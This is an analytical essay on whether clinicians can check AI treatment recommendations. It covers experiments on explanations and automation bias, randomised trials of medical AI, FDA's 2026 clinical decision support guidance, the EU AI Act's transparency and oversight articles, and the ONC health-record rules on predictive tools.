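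In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, McCradden (2021) argues that it is vital for clinicians to recognise and reject incorrect predictions, because even the best system will sometimes be wrong. She doubts that explanations will help them do this, since the clinicians in that experiment did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a list of the patient's features. She suggests that such a list makes the software seem to have considered the whole patient, when it has predicted only the risk that the patient will stop taking the drug. She would tell clinicians plainly what the model predicts and leave everything else to them.

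McCradden finds a hint of support in the clinicians who knew the most about machine learning. They relied on the advice less but rated it more useful, perhaps because they treated it as one consideration among several. This evidence is weak because they rejected nearly all the advice, most of which was right.

Some researchers still defend explanations for this purpose. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The radiologists could look at the marked spot and judge it for themselves, whereas a doctor given a recommended fluid dose has nothing comparable to look at.

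### Whether the trial measured what the patient wants

Even a large, well-run trial proves a benefit only on the outcomes it measured, and patients may care more about something else, as McDougall argued about rankings of cancer treatments. In McCradden's more ordinary example, a clinician prescribes a cheaper antidepressant because the patient cannot afford the one most likely to suit them. A study that scored the choice against a list of correct drugs might count it as an error.

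Grote worries that if only proven performance matters, the clinician's role is little more than deferring to the system, which leaves little room for doctor and patient to decide together. A patient told only that the software has been shown to work has nothing specific to question. She could question the advice if her doctor told her which outcome it aims at, which facts about her it used, and how it compares with the alternatives, even if the doctor couldn't explain the model's calculations. She might reply that she would accept a higher risk to stay out of hospital, or that her record lists a drug she stopped taking last year.

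Decisions about who gets scarce treatment also have to be fair. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients are eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines. They favour a transparent model with rules set in advance, even if it is less accurate, because patients are entitled to a fair procedure as well as a good average result. A patient who is refused dialysis may argue that the rule treats her unfairly, and a trial showing that the rule saves lives overall does not refute that.

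### What a trial can replace

These replies suggest that a trial can replace an explanation of the mechanism, because a benefit is real whatever produced it, but that clinicians still need to know what a recommendation means for a particular patient. This is broadly right, with two qualifications.

A trial can supply part of what a doctor needs to interpret a recommendation. It establishes which patients benefited, on what outcome and compared with what. Suppose the screen showed that 17% of patients died when doctors saw the system's advice and 20% when they did not, and that the trial had excluded people on dialysis. This would help a doctor with two of the five checks, right patient and credible benefit, more than a chart of feature attributions would. She would still have to remember that the three-point difference is the average effect of using the system. Many patients in the trial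 would have received much the same treatment anyway, so the figure does not measure the benefit of the dose on her screen.

Even when a trial has shown that the software benefits patients on average, a doctor still needs to see one part of its mechanism, the inputs. Some patients in any trial will have had missing or outdated test results, and the average benefit already reflects any harm this caused. But if a doctor can see that the software used yesterday's lactate for her patient, she can repeat the test instead of risking that harm.

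A display that encourages doctors to judge the advice for themselves could also reduce the benefit measured in the trial, if they overrule good advice more often than bad. Trials are therefore also needed to test whether interpretable output helps patients.

### What trials had found by late 2026

Researchers have run many randomised trials of medical AI, but only some concern treatment. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, searched for trials in real healthcare settings up to January 2026 and included 54. They classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Fifteen of the trials tested systems that predicted outcomes or supported clinicians' decisions, a group that includes risk scores as well as treatment recommendations. Results in this group varied depending on how well the system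 fitted into clinical work.

A positive result does not necessarily mean that patients became healthier. The main outcomes in the 54 trials ranged from blood sugar control to the number of polyps found during colonoscopy, and the reviewers considered the trial authors' interpretation when classifying results. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting, so the review offers no direct evidence on Grote's main concern, whether a benefit found in one place carries over to another. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues cite earlier, less favourable reviews, in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in trials did no better than standard care.

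*From assistance to autonomy*, a 2026 review of AI in heart medicine, describes a conference presentation that covered 13 studies and reported that AI roughly halved the odds of death in heart failure and sepsis. Only seven of the studies were randomised, and the figures cover many kinds of AI intervention, so they are little evidence of whether doctors should follow a recommended drug or dose.

Ceccarelli and colleagues looked for trials that compared AI with standard care or another approach without AI, so their review cannot show whether patients do better with interpretable recommendations than with plain ones. The insulin experiment by He and colleagues compared a plain dose with an explained one, but it measured how close clinicians came to specialists' doses, not patient outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, still called for prospective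 studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with an explanation and a statement of uncertainty.

The size of such a trial may be one obstacle. Suppose plain advice cuts deaths from 20% to 17%, and a better display would cut them further, to 16%. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,600 patients per group to detect the first effect and about 21,600 per group to detect the second. Testing whether the display helps doctors reject bad advice would take far fewer people, but researchers would then have to assume that better decisions lead to better outcomes.

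## What regulators require clinicians to be shown

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have already set rules on what clinicians should be able to see, without waiting for trials of interpretable recommendations.

### How software can avoid device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that recommends treatments can count as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets all four of these criteria:

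1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its makers intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

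If software meets the first three criteria, its interpretability determines whether clinicians or FDA will be the main check on it. The software is a device, and FDA oversees its safety and effectiveness, unless clinicians can review the basis of its advice. If they can, FDA does not examine the software before hospitals start using it, and clinicians are expected to catch its mistakes.

This division of labour makes sense only if clinicians can do the review. The fourth criterion concerns what developers intend, not how well clinicians manage, and developers generally decide for themselves whether their products qualify. The government can withdraw the exemption if it finds that a product is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Even under FDA oversight, most medical AI devices in the United States reached the market without a clinical trial, as Babic and colleagues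 noted.

### What FDA recommends showing

FDA explains how it interprets the four criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in another way. FDA recommends that they provide:

1. the purpose or intended use of the software, including which clinicians should use it and for which patients;
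2. the inputs it requires, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
3. a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, covering the general method, the data and the results of validation studies;
4. relevant facts about the individual patient, including unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The first three can be in the labelling, which includes the manual, but the fourth has to come with the recommendation. FDA also wants developers to show the information that matters most to the decision first and make further detail available, to avoid overloading clinicians.

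One of FDA's examples is a program for people with end-stage renal disease, whose kidneys have permanently failed. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record, and lists treatment options based on practice guidelines. The program meets the fourth criterion because it gives the clinician all four kinds of information. It identifies its intended use, users and patients. The decision is not urgent, and FDA expects the clinicians to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. The program lists its inputs and their quality requirements. It names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them, and includes a plain-language explanation of how its developers built and validated the algorithm. It also shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information was missing.

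Suppose the list includes a kidney transplant. The display shows that the patient meets the guideline's laboratory criteria but has no recent heart test in her record. Her doctor can look up the guideline, correct an outdated laboratory value, and order the heart test. But FDA's example does not mention what the patient wants. A frail 85-year-old might prefer treatment for her symptoms to regular dialysis, and the doctor would have to ask her.

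The table compares FDA's recommendations with the five checks.

| What FDA recommends showing | Checks it supports | What the clinician may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Right patient; part of right goal | What the developers trained the model to predict or maximise |
| Inputs and their quality | Right inputs | Whether this patient's recorded values are correct |
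| Method, data and validation | Right patient; credible benefit | Evidence that patients do better, if the studies measured only accuracy |
| Facts about the patient, including missing ones | Right inputs; right patient | Important facts that the software never considers |

None of the four items covers whether the options are the right ones. That check depends on the third criterion, under which the FDA generally expects software to offer a list of options.

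Clinicians get the least help with checking whether the model has the right goal, because a statement of intended use can accurately describe the software's purpose without revealing what the model calculates. For the product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a doctor would also have needed to know that it predicted costs. A developer might disclose this when describing the method, but FDA does not list it among the items to include.

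### How little concerns the model's inner workings

FDA recommends summarizing the general method at a level of detail that suits the user, and gives "statistical modeling" and "AI/ML techniques" as examples of approaches a developer might name. The summary can include the program's logic but does not have to. FDA is mostly concerned with what NIST calls interpretability.

FDA also wants some explanation, because it thinks clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. One of the agency's examples of software that fails the fourth criterion suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the record, how the developers separated the training and test data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

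The developer of a black-box model would probably have to use feature attribution to identify those variables. The guidance does not mention testing whether the attribution is faithful to the model, so an unfaithful one might help a product qualify for the exemption.

Two other examples show that a program's exemption can depend on the documents it provides rather than on its model. Both programs rank approved treatments using results from clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program can be exempt because it provides the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings. With the reports, a psychiatrist could judge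 for herself whether the benefit was credible, but reading several would take longer than most appointments.

### Why urgent decisions fail the fourth criterion

FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may therefore be exempt from device requirements, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is not.

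FDA also classes software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device. A system that recommends doses for the next few hours of sepsis treatment, as the AI Clinician does, would almost certainly be a device too. The simulated-ward experiment therefore tested how well doctors check a kind of advice for which their review is not the only safeguard under American law.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's analysis, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. That citation is weak support, but researchers have since demonstrated the bias in medicine, for instance among radiologists reading mammograms. There is less evidence that urgency worsens the bias in clinicians. FDA is still right on the simpler point that doctors cannot review information they have no time to read.

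It is harder to tell which decisions are urgent because FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington, another law firm, points out. Cooley takes FDA's examples to mean decisions that need a response within about 24 hours. But FDA also puts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure in this category, without stating how far ahead the software predicts.

### When software may recommend a single treatment

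In its previous guidance, from 2022, FDA held that software recommending one specific treatment failed the third criterion, so developers had to offer a list of treatments. This is still officially its interpretation, but since January 2026 FDA has not intended to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

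Supporters of the change thought the old rule was impractical. Covington argues that it seemed to require a list of treatments even when only one made sense, which could conflict with good clinical practice. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes a broader concern from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, that developers would limit their products' capabilities to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation.

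Both law articles note that FDA has not explained how to decide whether only one option is appropriate. This gap is serious because specialists often disagree, as they did over MYCIN's recommendation of penicillin alone. If a developer wrongly decides that only one drug is appropriate, the doctor has no list of alternatives that might lead her to question the choice.

There is little evidence that listing several treatment options protects patients. In the latest sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a single recommendation made decisions at least as good as those made by physicians who saw several options. The FDA's new policy would be easier to defend if it required developers to make the alternatives available on request and state why they had ruled them out.

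FDA may also have relaxed what developers need to disclose about their methods. In 2022 it recommended that they describe the algorithm's logic or methods. National Law Review interprets the 2026 wording as allowing other descriptions of the general approach, which would make it easier for complex AI products to qualify. FDA made these revisions without first seeking public comment.

Language models are a particular problem for these criteria. A model can provide much of what FDA wants clinicians to see by listing its inputs, giving reasons and citing a guideline, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached the advice. Covington notes that the guidance does not address how generative AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 asking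 for feedback on the "unique risks" of generative AI.

### The EU AI Act

European law does not exempt software just because a clinician can review its advice. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk and therefore requires, among other things, that its output be interpretable.

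Article 3 of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider, usually the developer, intends for it. This includes the context and conditions of use described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Because sales materials count, a company that advertises that its software chooses the best treatment could not easily argue later that the software was only for estimating risk.

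Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital. The provider's instructions must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, the input data and how well the system works for particular groups. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps explain the output and information that helps deployers interpret it. The Act lists these two kinds of information separately, much as NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability.

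Providers must also record "what the system is designed to optimise for" in the technical documentation, which is for regulators, but the Act does not specifically require them to include this in the instructions. If a company sold the AI Clinician in Europe, regulators could read that it maximises survival at 90 days, while doctors might learn only that it recommends treatment for sepsis.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness alone may not achieve much. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' COVID-19 study had been warned of wrong predictions and still accepted most of them.

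These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, hospitals have to rely on the existing device rules and their contracts for this information.

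### The American rule on health records

A separate US rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records, but it is about to lose its main requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to National Law Review.

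Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, lists some of them: who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists unsuitable uses. Users must be able to see the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

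The rule covers any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction or recommendation. Its aim, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was to help users decide whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The source attributes help mainly with two of the five checks, right patient and credible benefit. But they describe the tool in general, so a doctor sees the same facts for every patient and cannot learn from them, for example, that the software used yesterday's lactate.

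ONC has now removed the requirement in its HTI-5 final rule. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule also ends a requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The whole rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, for an estimated saving of $1.55 billion.

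According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that complying discouraged investment. ONC also considered algorithm safety a matter for FDA and for a federal anti-discrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health records, welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5 without singling out this one.

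A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the source attributes. Some argued that the main readers were the hospital teams that choose software and monitor its safety, rather than doctors at the bedside. This argument is strong because a doctor treating one patient could not have discovered the Epic Sepsis Model's error rate, but a hospital committee can ask how the vendor validated a score before buying it.

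Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they do. A large hospital system may have the staff and bargaining power to do this, but a small rural hospital may not. The commentary also warns that many of these tools fall outside FDA's device review. FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion still apply to those tools, but FDA does not check before the tools go on sale that developers have followed the recommendations.

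### Whether anyone tests the clinician's review

FDA comes closest to requiring such a test in one sentence of its guidance, where it says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It does not specify which cases, how many clinicians should take part or what result would be good enough.

Regulators expect more from makers of regulated devices. FDA recommends testing a device with its intended users if mistakes in using it could cause serious harm, and European law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of such mistakes. But these device requirements don't apply to exempt software, which depends most on the clinician's review.

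ONC's certification programme has a usability requirement, safety-enhanced design, under which developers test parts of their record software with users. The proposed version of HTI-5 would have removed it, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, but Pennic reports that ONC kept its basic usability requirements in the final rule. These tests can show whether a doctor can find a warning or enter an order correctly, but developers do not have to include a wrong recommendation to see whether she rejects it.

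The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and design them for human oversight, but it does not specifically require evidence that clinicians catch a system's errors.

Authorities could also learn from how often reviewers change an AI's decisions. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records showing that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised this to 84%. The reviewers did more than confirm the AI's decisions, but these figures do not show whether their changes were right.

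A direct test would show clinicians from the intended group a mixture of good and bad recommendations in the actual display, then measure how often they accepted the good ones and rejected the bad ones. Festor and colleagues did much of this with 38 doctors in their simulated ward, which suggests the test is feasible. The bad recommendations should include moderately wrong doses as well as absurd ones. For many treatments, experts would first have to agree on which recommendations are bad, and the regulator would have to decide how many bad ones a clinician may accept before the software counts as a device.
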